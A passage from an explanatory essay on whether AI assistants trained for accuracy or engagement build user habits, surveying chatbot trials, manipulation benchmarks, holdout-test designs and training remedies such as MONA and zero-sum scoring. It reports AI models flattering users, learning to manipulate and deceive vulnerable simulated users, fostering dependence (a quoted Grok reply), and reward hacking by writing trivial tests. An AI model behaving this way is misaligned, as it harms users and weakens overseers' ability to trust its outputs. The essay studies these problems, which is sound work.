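People who use an app without thinking may conclude they are addicted to it. In 2025 Anderson and Wood published a survey of 1,204 American adults who use Instagram. According to Particle News' *USC study finds many adults overstate Instagram addiction*, 18 percent at least partly agreed that they were addicted, and 5 percent strongly agreed. Only about 2 percent had symptoms consistent with possible addiction, such as cravings, loss of control, or distress when they couldn't use the app.

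According to the publisher's press release in Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*, the findings suggest that habit drives excessive use for most people. A low rate of addiction symptoms can't establish this alone, because people may also use Instagram heavily because they enjoy it. The result does show that the number of people who call themselves addicted is a poor measure of addiction, and it would be a poor measure of habit for the same reason.

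News coverage may encourage people to confuse habit with addiction. Anderson and Wood counted 4,383 American articles from November 2021 to November 2024 that used the term "social media addiction", and only 50 that used "social media habit". According to the release, the language of addiction may make people think worse of their own use. The distinction also affects what a company can do about the problem. Moving the Instagram icon to another screen might stop someone who opens it on the sofa out of habit, but someone with a craving would look for it.

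### What chatbot developers reward

Chatbot users can rate replies, and developers can train the model on those ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, a few days after releasing it, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the next month that the update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in an A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

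This was a failure of training for approval, which is different from training for engagement or accuracy. A user may approve of a reply and never come back, or come back daily to a chatbot they often rate badly. Users also usually rate a reply too soon for the rating to reward a model for building habits.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about how much time people spent on ChatGPT or how often they clicked than about whether they had done what they came to do. It said it also paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that they found the product useful.

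Return visits measure engagement but, like the log of lunch orders, they don't show whether people act from habit. The statement described how the company measures success, and doesn't show that it trained a model to increase return visits. But if a company used return visits to choose between versions of a model, that would be an outer loop, and it could reward habits if each version kept its users long enough for habits to form.

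For the 2024 paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this led to better feedback. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving normally with the others.

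The simulated users couldn't form habits, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about habit formation. It does suggest that averages could mislead anyone looking for habits in real users. If a model learned to encourage routine use only among the few people most likely to take it up, average behavior across all users would hardly change.

### Do people keep using a chatbot?

In the most direct test so far, a chatbot did worse than word games. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants received $110 for completing the study, plus up to $10 a week for taking part every day. Both groups took part on about 6.6 days a week.

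Four weeks after the study ended, the researchers asked participants whether they had carried on. Sixty-five people from each group replied:

| Use after the study | Chatbot | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Continued at all | 14 (22%) | 40 (62%) |
| Still using it after four weeks | 6 (9%) | 26 (40%) |

The difference in how many people continued is far too large to be chance. Guingrich and Graziano had predicted only that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the games. They call continued use a habit but didn't measure automaticity, so some players may have kept playing just because they enjoyed the games.

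The trial is therefore better evidence about engagement than about habit, and even its evidence about engagement is limited. The participants hadn't sought out a companion chatbot, so they may have had less use for one than Replika's usual customers do. Payment and reminders also kept them taking part for three weeks, and both then stopped. The researchers therefore measured how much use continued without the incentive, as Acland and Levy did with people they had paid to go to the gym. Three weeks is also a short time for habits to form, although the word-game players had the same amount of time as the chatbot users.

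The games probably had an advantage because they fit more easily into a daily routine. Wordle offers one new puzzle a day that takes a few minutes, so a player can easily do it at breakfast or on the train. A conversation with a chatbot has no natural time to begin or end. If this explains the result, an assistant that delivered a short briefing at 8 a.m. might build habits more easily than one that was available all day, though the trial didn't test this.

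Guingrich and Graziano also summarize earlier experiments, which measured outcomes other than automaticity and had mixed results. In a three-week study, 118 people had seven short conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku and liked it less over time. In a five-week study of 149 people, those encouraged to talk to a chatbot every day became more attached to it but not more dependent on it. In a third study, researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who spent longer on it reported slightly more emotional dependence and problematic use. But participants largely chose how long to spend, so people who were already becoming dependent may have used it more.

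### Repeated use and closeness

An assistant with more information about its user might be more habit-forming. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested some possible effects of having this information. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a survey, and a third received no information about the person.

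People felt closer to the chatbot after each session, by an average of 0.15 points on the study's scale, or about 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth. This increase didn't differ reliably between the three versions. People also reported more willingness to follow the chatbot's advice as the days went on. After the first session, willingness was about 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations lower with the personalized versions than with the version that had no information about the user. It then rose faster with the version that had a survey profile than with the unpersonalized one.

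People disclosed more about themselves from session to session when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate task at the end of the study, they also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, though not more of its impossible ones. The difference in accepted suggestions may be due to chance, because it came from an exploratory analysis with no correction for multiple comparisons.

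The experiment measured closeness, reliance and disclosure, not automaticity. It couldn't measure whether people would return of their own accord, because everyone in the analysis was paid for completing all five sessions. It also had no group without a chatbot, so some of the change over the week could have come from answering the same questions every day or from relaxing into the study.

Its results still bear on the claim about accuracy, because an assistant can easily predict someone who follows its advice. If users become more willing to take advice with each session, the assistant's forecasts could improve through repeated use, without any habit or change in training. Personalization, which should help an assistant forecast what people do, at first made them less willing to follow its suggestions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know someone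 before any rapport has formed.

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, found that people's feelings about one chatbot can carry over to another. They surveyed 303 people who already had an AI companion, then had 110 of them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, people saw the generic chatbot differently from their own companion, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge.

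The researchers asked about attachment, closeness and signs of dependence such as distress when use stops. A habit would be less likely than attachment to transfer to another app, because it ties an action to a context. Someone used to opening one companion app at bedtime would not automatically open a different one, however similar the conversations felt. A rival company could therefore take over a user's attachment more easily than their bedtime habit.

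### A year of use and a sense of dependence

Only one of these studies covers a period long enough for most habits to form. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters and other chatbot personas. It surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months, by which time 108 had stopped using the platform.

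The study's *interaction intensity* measure reflects how much chatting had become part of someone's everyday life. Other things being equal, someone one standard deviation above average at the start was 0.43 standard deviations above average a year later. Greater intensity also predicted continued chatbot use, with each additional unit nearly doubling the odds, which would raise a 50 percent chance of continuing to about 66 percent. Neither using a chatbot for companionship nor confiding in it predicted who would continue.

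This is what we would expect if routine keeps people coming back more than emotional closeness does. But intense use isn't necessarily automatic, and a lasting reason for use would produce the same pattern. Someone who is lonely, or who enjoys writing stories with fictional characters, may chat just as deliberately after a year as on the first day. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't take part in the second survey. The analysis adjusts for this, but no adjustment can fully show what those people went on to do.

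The same survey links sustained use to lower well-being. Heavier users reported spending less time with other people in person, which was itself linked to lower well-being and accounts for most of the association. The links are small and observational, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of their friends. Either way, a company that measured only return visits would count these users as a success.

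In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four (26 percent) agreed that they were dependent on AI. How strongly people agreed correlated more with frequency of use (0.53) than with any motive or design feature the study reports. Participants described dependence as a combination of constant use, a wish for efficiency and handing tasks to the chatbot. Some felt that their own abilities were declining as a result.

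People who considered themselves dependent didn't score as dependent on existing questionnaires. The Instagram survey found a similar mismatch, but the two research teams drew nearly opposite conclusions. Anderson and Wood hold that people overestimate their addiction. Milton and colleagues suspect that the questionnaires miss what dependence on AI is like, because these largely adapt clinical ideas about addiction.

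Habit could explain part of both mismatches. A student who pastes every assignment into a chatbot before reading it might feel dependent, yet have no cravings and no distress when the chatbot is unavailable. But the same student might do this deliberately to save an hour. Milton and colleagues asked about frequency, motives and dependence, but their reported results don't separate automatic use from deliberate use. A student who can no longer do the work alone would also keep using the chatbot, for a reason other than habit or preference.

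### Why these findings don't carry over to accuracy

The evidence that engagement goes along with habit is much better for social media than for chatbots. The Facebook and headline studies measured automaticity and found that people who use a site more often also use it more automatically. None of the chatbot user studies described here reports measuring automaticity. They show that some people become attached to chatbots, rely on them or keep using them for a year, while others lose interest once they are no longer paid.

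Even the social media studies compare users rather than products with different objectives. Nobody has compared the habits people form on a version of Facebook run to maximize engagement with those they form on a version run for some other purpose. The studies are consistent with optimizing for engagement building habits, and companies plainly have a motive to do it. But people also form habits around products such as toothbrushes, which nobody has optimized for engagement.

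An accuracy objective would add a further complication, because it might not even favour the same product. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, an engagement objective would favour the word games, which kept far more of their players. Suppose instead that each product's developer had to forecast whether a participant would continue after the study, and knew only the average for the group. The lowest possible expected Brier loss is p(1 − p):

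| Forecast | Chatbot | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone continues at all | 0.169 | 0.237 |
| Whether someone is still using it after four weeks | 0.084 | 0.240 |

Both forecasts are more accurate for the chatbot, because it is easier to predict that almost everyone will leave than to predict which half will stay. An accuracy objective would therefore favour the product that people abandoned. It might favour the games instead if the developer could identify which users were likely to play, or if the forecast were of the exact time they play. The example shows only that a product's success at keeping users isn't evidence that it makes them predictable.

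The Facebook study has a similar gap. It models the average time between posts, but Anderson and Wood don't report whether the timing varied less for people with strong habits. Someone who posts automatically whenever they feel bored could be as hard to predict as their boredom. If habitual posters do ignore likes, a forecaster doesn't need to see the likes to predict their posts. But the effect was so small that this would hardly improve the forecasts.

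A company also wouldn't need to measure automaticity to forecast posting. In that study, the wait between posts had a correlation of −0.31 with a person's habit score and −0.52 with the number of posts they had made in a typical week. Past frequency therefore accounts for about 27 percent of the variation in waiting times, and the habit score for about 10 percent. This fits the toothbrushing studies, in which a simple count of past behaviour predicted as well as an estimate of habit strength did.

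Engagement and predictive accuracy may also call for different rewards. Milton and colleagues cite a review that lists unpredictably timed rewards among the design features that weaken people's control over their use of technology. If a feed is only sometimes enjoyable, people have a reason to keep checking it. But according to the neural autopilot theory, people act without deliberation when rewards are reliable, so an unpredictable feed should keep them alert to what it offers. A company that wanted engagement might accept that, while one that wanted accurate predictions would have more reason to make each visit similar to the last.

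## How to tell a cultivated habit from a better prediction

Suppose the lunch assistant's average log loss falls from 0.60 to 0.38 over six months. Its developer may have trained a better model. The assistant may instead be using reminders to steer its users, who would become as unpredictable as before if the reminders stopped. Or its users may have formed habits that would last without the assistant. All three lower the log loss, so we can't tell from the score which has happened. Tracking each user's predictability over time, as the gym study did, doesn't help either, because predictability could rise in all three cases.

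### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the change

Companies often use A/B tests to settle questions of cause. They assign people at random to two versions of something and compare the averages. Shmueli and Tafti explain why such a test would probably not show a business customer that a platform had changed people's behaviour to fit its forecasts. Suppose the insurer in their ride-sharing scenario tests a safe-driving discount on 1,000 drivers. Without the insurer knowing, the ride-sharing company has already pushed 200 of them towards its forecasts, and they now use the app for ten more minutes a day. Random assignment puts about 100 of these drivers in each group of 500. Average use therefore rises by about two minutes in both groups, and the difference between the groups is about the same as if the platform had influenced nobody.

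This test measures the effect of the discount. It can't detect the platform's influence because that influence is equally strong in both groups. To detect it, the insurer would have to know which drivers the platform had influenced. Shmueli and Tafti also think it unlikely that anyone could infer the accuracy on uninfluenced drivers from the accuracy on influenced ones, because the calculation needs quantities that are hard or impossible to estimate.

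The assistant's developer is better placed to tell the difference, because it decides who gets reminders. But if it compares two versions and scores each only on its own users, a version can score higher either by forecasting better or by making its users' behavior more regular.

### Scoring both models on both groups

The developer can tell a cultivated habit from a better prediction by keeping a random group of users away from the assistant. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a group for medical risk scores. One of its examples is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. Doctors can give aspirin to patients with a high score, which prevents some cases. A new score fitted to those patients' records would then underestimate the danger for similar patients. Under the proposal, doctors would treat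 a randomly chosen group by ordinary best practice, without calculating a score, and researchers would fit the new score to that group's records.

For the lunch assistant, the unexposed group could order through the same app but would get no suggestions or reminders. The exposed group would use the assistant normally for six months. Both the old model and the new one would then forecast everyone's orders for a month, without showing unexposed users any forecasts. Here are some invented results:

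| Average log loss | Old model | New model | Gain from the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed users | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Exposed users | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Gain from exposure | 0.15 | 0.17 | |

The whole improvement, from the old model on unexposed users to the new model on exposed ones, is 0.22. It has three parts:

$$0.22 = \underbrace{0.05}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{0.15}_{\text{changed behaviour}} + \underbrace{0.02}_{\text{interaction}}$$

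The new model is 0.05 better on people the assistant has never influenced, so that much of the improvement is learning. The old model can't have learned anything since its release, yet it does 0.15 better on exposed users, so their behaviour must have become easier to predict. The remaining 0.02 arises because the new model improves more on exposed users than on unexposed ones. It may have learned patterns that the assistant created, such as orders that follow a reminder. Under the equation that first defined steering, this 0.02 is steering too, which brings the total to 0.17. Either way, learning accounts for less than a quarter of an improvement that the developer might have credited entirely to the model.

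These figures mean little unless the groups are comparable. Both models should use only information that the developer has for everyone, which excludes, for example, whether a user opened the last reminder. The developer also has to keep scoring people who stop using the assistant. Otherwise the exposed group could look more predictable only because its irregular members had left. If colleagues order together, one person's reminder can affect the whole office, so it would be better to randomize offices than individuals.

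The unexposed group doesn't have to be large. If users' average losses have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the developer holds out 400 people, that group's average has a standard error of 0.2/√400 = 0.01. With a much larger exposed group, a difference of 0.15 would be clear, but one of 0.02 could still be chance.

Sometimes a developer can't withhold the system from anyone. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, describes methods that work with data a model has already influenced. One gives a model the earlier predictions as an extra input, so that it can learn how they affect outcomes. This works only if the data let researchers separate the predictions' effect from other causes. Another method, from *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), is meant to distinguish changes caused by a model's predictions from changes that would have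 happened anyway. Ordinary methods for detecting change can't do this. Its tests include three datasets to which the researchers added the influence artificially, so they don't show how well it would detect influence on real users. Neither method would show whether a change in behaviour was a habit.

### Switching off, changing the context and offering something better

The 0.15 could come entirely from reminders that are still arriving. To find out, the developer can stop all suggestions for a random half of the exposed users and keep forecasting their orders silently. Suppose the new model's loss on this half rises from 0.38 to 0.50, compared with 0.55 for people who never had the assistant. Then 0.12 of the 0.17 difference that exposure made depended on continued prompting, and 0.05 remained after the prompting stopped.

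The model has to know that the reminders have stopped. Take a user who ordered on 95 percent of days with reminders and goes back to 60 percent without them. A model that still forecasts 95 percent has an expected log loss of

$$-0.6\ln 0.95-0.4\ln 0.05 \approx 1.23$$

whereas the best forecast for this user has a loss of 0.67. The developer could wrongly conclude that the user had become far less predictable than before the assistant arrived. It should therefore refit the model to the first weeks without reminders and score it on later weeks.

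A user's choices can stay predictable without being habitual, since the assistant may have introduced them to a restaurant they now prefer. A change of context helps distinguish habit from preference, because noon at the usual desk can't trigger an order when the user is somewhere else. Users travel and change offices on their own, but these moves also change which restaurants deliver, so an order that stops may not have been a habit. Buyalskaya and colleagues point out a similar uncertainty in research on habits. Attempts to change habits often work best after a change in someone's life, but it is unclear whether this is because familiar cues have gone or because prices and opportunities have changed.

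A developer could change the cue without changing the choice, for example by moving the order button to another screen for a random half of each group. Some people will order less because the button is harder to find. If ordering falls by 3 percentage points among unexposed users and by 15 among users whose reminders have stopped, the extra 12-point drop suggests that the old layout had come to trigger orders.

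The third test is a gentler version of the reward devaluation test, in which the app offers users something better. It could show the same noodles from another restaurant, with the same delivery time, for three dollars less. A user who compares options should usually switch, whereas one who acts from habit may tap the usual order without noticing. The new offer has to be as visible as the old one, or the test will measure the effect of the screen layout. The developer could ask afterwards whether people saw the offer, because someone who saw it and declined may be loyal to the first restaurant. The developer should also avoid comparing only the regular customers in each group, because the assistant may have turned some users into regulars, which would make the two sets no longer comparable.

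| Reason for the regular orders | Suggestions stop | Context changes | A better lunch appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders alone | Regularity ends | Regularity continues if the reminders do | User usually switches |
| Habit triggered by noon at the desk | Regularity lasts for a time | Regularity falls | User often carries on |
| Habit triggered by the notification | Regularity ends | Regularity continues if the notifications do | User often carries on |
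| Considered preference | Regularity lasts | Regularity lasts if the restaurant still delivers | User usually switches |

If a user has a habit of tapping "order" whenever the notification arrives, switching off suggestions would not reveal it, because that removes the cue. The result would look the same as if the user had only needed reminding. Showing the user a better offer while the notifications continue can distinguish the two cases. The developer should run each test on different users, since someone who has just gone a month without reminders is no longer a typical user.

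### Questionnaires and response times

The four-statement automaticity questionnaire measures automaticity directly, which none of these tests does. The developer could give it to both groups before exposure and again six months later. Buyalskaya and colleagues cite a review in which 98 percent of studies looked only at differences between people, which can't show how a habit develops in any one person. Asking the same people twice would help show how each person's habit changed, and random assignment would show whether the assistant caused the change.

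However, people's reports of their own behaviour can be very inaccurate. Buyalskaya and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 44 studies in which people's estimates of their digital media use correlated at only 0.38 with logged use. Self-reports about an assistant have a further problem, since someone whose lunch arrives by standing order could truthfully agree that they order "without thinking" because the assistant does the ordering.

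The app can record how long a user takes to tap "order" after the screen opens, which doesn't depend on the user's memory. A faster tap may mean the user is acting automatically, but a user can also tap quickly because the order is already filled in or because they decided on noodles at breakfast. At most, a fast tap shows that the user completes the order out of habit, not that they started it out of habit. Checking whether the user slows down when a new option appears may be more informative, since someone who is comparing options should slow down.

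### What existing tests of assistants measure

Krueger and colleagues use unit tests to examine a learning algorithm before it has any users. Other researchers test finished assistants for replies that might keep people coming back or weaken their control over their own choices. These benchmarks measure what a model writes, not whether users form habits.

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 660 prompts designed to elicit manipulative replies and scored one reply to each prompt. The "user retention" category, one of six, covers whether a chatbot tries to befriend the user, not whether the user returns. On average, models tried to befriend the user in 77 percent of replies in this category, ranging from 41 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 percent for Llama 3 70B. Those models are now several generations old.

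Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested whether assistants support people's ability to shape their own future. They used 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours, and another model marked the replies of 25 assistants:

| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual priority of the user's | 42.1% |
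| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer away | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to act as a partner or personal adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

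Two of these behaviours could raise an assistant's accuracy. Asking clarifying questions helps it learn what the user wants, and steering people from unusual priorities to conventional ones may make them easier to predict. Scores can change sharply between releases. On social boundaries, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 percent and the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7 percent. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

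More recent models do better on a related test. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages, taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations, and checked the replies against rules for chatbots, such as not flattering users or claiming human experiences. Grok 4.7 broke the rules in 13.8 percent of checks, GPT-6 Astra in 19.2 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6 percent. Grok 3, released 19 months before Grok 4.7, broke them in 67.3 percent.

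One rule forbids "engagement hooks", tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. This is the closest any of these benchmarks comes to testing for retention, but when Huang and colleagues slightly reworded the user's message, the verdict on this rule changed in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other rule.

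*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney et al., 2026) tested longer conversations, in which a language model played users who became more and more attached to a chatbot over as many as 12 exchanges. The chatbots' average scores for encouraging this attachment ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older, fast version of Grok, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scores from two judge models ranked the chatbots almost identically but led to different conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons testing whether a particular kind of pressure had an effect. In one conversation, Grok 4.1 Fast replied, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments." A person who took this advice might get used to asking the chatbot before anyone else, but the simulated user couldn't form a habit.

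Some of the behaviour these benchmarks test for is associated with longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that, in real chat logs, conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. This is only a correlation, and people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to send or receive such messages. The finding also concerns the length of a single conversation, not whether people come back.

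None of the four benchmarks can detect habits that take months to form. Huang and colleagues also advise developers to avoid excessive notifications and unpredictable rewards and to support time limits, but they left this advice out of their benchmark because it concerns the wider system or long-term use. Yet notifications, rewards and time limits are the features most likely to matter for habits. An assistant that asked "Your usual noodles?" at 11:55 every day would probably pass all four benchmarks, because each message is harmless on its own.

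### A month with real users

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 British adults for four weeks. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make its behavior more or less relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned each participant to a version to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday.

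In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Participants also became sadder about conversations ending, and this sadness grew slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. A single-session test would have overstated how much people would keep liking these versions and missed the growing attachment.

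Kirk and colleagues also report that 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of dependency. But about 28 percent would show both changes if the two were unrelated, since wanting rose for 68 percent of participants and liking fell for 41 percent. The randomized comparison is better evidence. It implies that for every 23 people who talk to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show this pattern.

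To avoid relying only on self-report, the researchers let people choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 percent did. The odds were twice as high as in a separate study whose participants talked to the AI only once, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Saying goodbye is a deliberate act, so it may be a sign of attachment but is weak evidence of habit. The study also required a conversation every weekday, so it couldn't show who would have opened the app unprompted. A trial of habit could use a similar design but would need to let people skip days and probably run longer than four weeks.

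### Cost, privacy and consent

People in an unexposed group miss whatever good the system does. With the pre-eclampsia score, doctors choose less accurately which of them should get aspirin. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a holdout group is still often the more ethical choice, because without one, errors in an updated score affect everybody. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the total harm need only grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients, so eight times as many patients would mean four times the harm.

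Going without lunch suggestions does people little harm, but they may have to do so for a long time, because most health habits take two to five months to form. The unexposed group has to avoid every version of the assistant throughout. Even a company that releases a new model every few hours could manage this by withholding every model's suggestions from that group. If people have come to depend on suggestions, switching them off can do more harm than never providing them. A developer could reasonably switch off lunch suggestions as a test, but not reminders to take medicine.

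The unexposed group also loses privacy, because the company records and forecasts the behaviour of people who get no assistance. Testing for habit is more intrusive still, since it requires recording the time and place of each action and sometimes what was on the screen. A phone could calculate the log loss of predictions about its owner and send the company only a weekly average, which would be enough to compare the groups.

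Consent is harder to reconcile with the measurement, because people who know that a company is testing whether they order from habit will probably pay more attention to their orders, which could disrupt the habit. Users could instead agree in advance to a range of experiments without knowing when each will happen, and get a full explanation afterwards. Kirk and colleagues obtained informed consent and monitored participants' welfare throughout. Randomly assigning those who agree still gives a fair comparison, but the result applies only to people like them. People who most dislike being influenced may be the most likely to refuse, so the trial could overstate how easily the assistant changes users in general.

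## Objectives, penalties and rules against habit-building

Suppose a holdout test shows that the lunch assistant has been building habits its users never asked for. The developer could stop rewarding the assistant for having predictable users, penalize it for changing their behavior, or redesign the product. Governments could also restrict which designs companies use.

### Counting only today's forecast

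The simplest change is to make the learner myopic by rewarding each forecast only for its own day. Building a habit would then reduce the assistant's accuracy somewhat at first and bring no later reward. Most training already uses short horizons, and ordinary myopic learners almost always passed Krueger and colleagues' unit tests.

Myopic training doesn't discourage the 11:55 reminder, because the reminder is rewarded the same day. It can also overlook slow harms. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but reduces the user's trust later. A recommender that optimizes only one step ahead always chooses the clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. Similarly, a myopic lunch assistant would keep sending reminders that eventually annoy the user into muting it. The paper concludes that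 no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

Companies also have commercial reasons to optimize for longer-term results. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a Pinterest system that credits a recommendation with the engagement that follows it later in the session. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) instead argue for longer horizons so that training accounts for how months of use affect people's skills, relationships and sense of control, which ratings of single replies miss. They also warn that recommender companies have mostly measured long-term value by retention, which can rise along with addiction. Long-run accuracy would also be a poor measure of that value, because it would again reward building habits.

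Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to plan ahead without rewarding a system for what it later brings about. At each step, the system receives its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in future:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r_{\text{immediate}} + r_{\text{approval}}$$

Training maximizes this sum for the current step only. The overseer must judge the action without seeing its consequences, so a plan gets approval only if it looks good in advance. Suppose the assistant's immediate reward is its negative Brier loss. A reminder that raises ordering from 60 to 95 percent of days then increases that reward by 0.24 − 0.0475 = 0.1925 a day. An overseer who thought the reminder was bad for the user could give it an approval score of −0.2, which would outweigh that gain.

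In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward, but its code did much better on separate, high-quality tests. But when the overseer's approval depended on actual outcomes, multi-step tricks could return. The lunch assistant's overseer would therefore have to judge reminders without waiting to see which ones produced satisfied, regular customers.

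MONA can't correct an overseer who approves of the wrong thing. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested a standard preference model, the kind developers use to score replies when training assistants. The model sometimes preferred replies that could weaken users' control over their own decisions, although it had no strong preference for them. Such a model might score the 11:55 reminder highly because it saves the user effort. Farquhar and colleagues also warned that MONA could stop systems from learning good strategies that no overseer would think of, and in 2025 they advised against using it for the systems of the time.

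### Moving assistants between users

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy when an outer loop selects versions by their results. The developer runs many versions in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every version to a different copy after each step. With ten versions of the lunch assistant and ten groups of users, each version would serve a different group every morning. If a version gave up some accuracy today to make its users more regular, the version that served them tomorrow would get the benefit. Because selection compares versions with one another, the first version would then be less likely to be selected.

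In the unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared after every step, in which learners still cooperated with their future selves up to 20 percent of the time. With swapping, none of the Q-learning runs ended up mostly cooperating.

Swapping failed in the simulated news recommender, where it had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed when the outer loop was running. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit that setting because the groups of users start out identical and then diverge, so the best recommendations for one group may be wrong for the next.

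In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) repeated the test with a slightly altered simulation. At first, swapping slowed the change in users' interests, but only because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommender more accurate, and users' interests changed more in the end. Since the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, an accurate recommender that keeps showing them the same topics narrows their interests, even if it isn't rewarded for doing so.

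The lunch assistant could have the same problem. Swapping removes the reward for making a user's behavior more regular in the future, but if all ten versions send a reminder because it improves that day's forecast, every user still gets one every day, and habits may form.

### Paying forecasters only for beating each other

Hudson's zero-sum scoring makes forecasters compete on the same event. With n forecasters, the expected score of forecaster i is

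$$S_i = s(p_i, q) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} s(p_j, q)$$

where p_i is its forecast, q is the true probability and s is an ordinary proper score for which higher is better. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the average of its rivals' scores, so the payments always add up to zero.

The subtraction removes the reward for an easy user. Suppose two forecasters predict whether someone will order lunch, and s is the Brier loss with its sign reversed. Both losses contain the same entropy, p(1 − p), which cancels:

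$$S_1 = (p-f_2)^2-(p-f_1)^2$$

If both forecasts are correct, each forecaster earns zero, whether the user orders on 60 percent of days or 95.

Hudson designed the method for the Othman–Sandholm problem. In this problem, one restaurant has a 50 percent chance of delivering on time and another has a 25 percent chance, and a forecaster gains by understating the better restaurant's chance. Suppose there are two forecasters, and the user picks the restaurant with the most favourable forecast from either. The proof involves finding an equilibrium, a set of forecasts in which no forecaster can do better by changing only its own.

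Either forecaster can guarantee itself a score of zero by copying the other. Since the scores add up to zero, both must expect exactly zero in any equilibrium. Suppose both forecasters give the first restaurant only a 20 percent chance, so the user picks the second. If one of them switches to the true 50 percent, the user picks the first restaurant. With log scores, the honest forecaster then expects

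$$\ln 0.5-\left(0.5\ln 0.2+0.5\ln 0.8\right)\approx 0.22$$

This is more than zero, so the shared lie was not an equilibrium. Exaggeration fails for a similar reason. If one forecaster gives the second restaurant a 90 percent chance, the user goes there, and the other forecaster can win by reporting the true 25 percent. So in every equilibrium, the user picks the restaurant that is actually better. Hudson also proves that a scoring rule that treats all outcomes and forecasters alike must be zero-sum to achieve this, so a developer is unlikely to arrive at one by accident.

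Hudson tested zero-sum training on a simulated user with eight options and eight possible outcomes. The training let the model learn from how its forecasts changed the user's choices. Without competition, the model became very accurate about the options the user took, but its accuracy across all options rose briefly and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy and the user's results kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in a model that had already learned it, and it worked best when the model competed against a slightly different version of itself.

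The forecasters in this experiment could influence the user only through their forecasts. A lunch assistant also sends reminders, and the proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Here is what the assistant would earn under the two-forecaster Brier score:

| Situation | Assistant's forecast | Rival's forecast | True probability | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
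| Reminder that both know about | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
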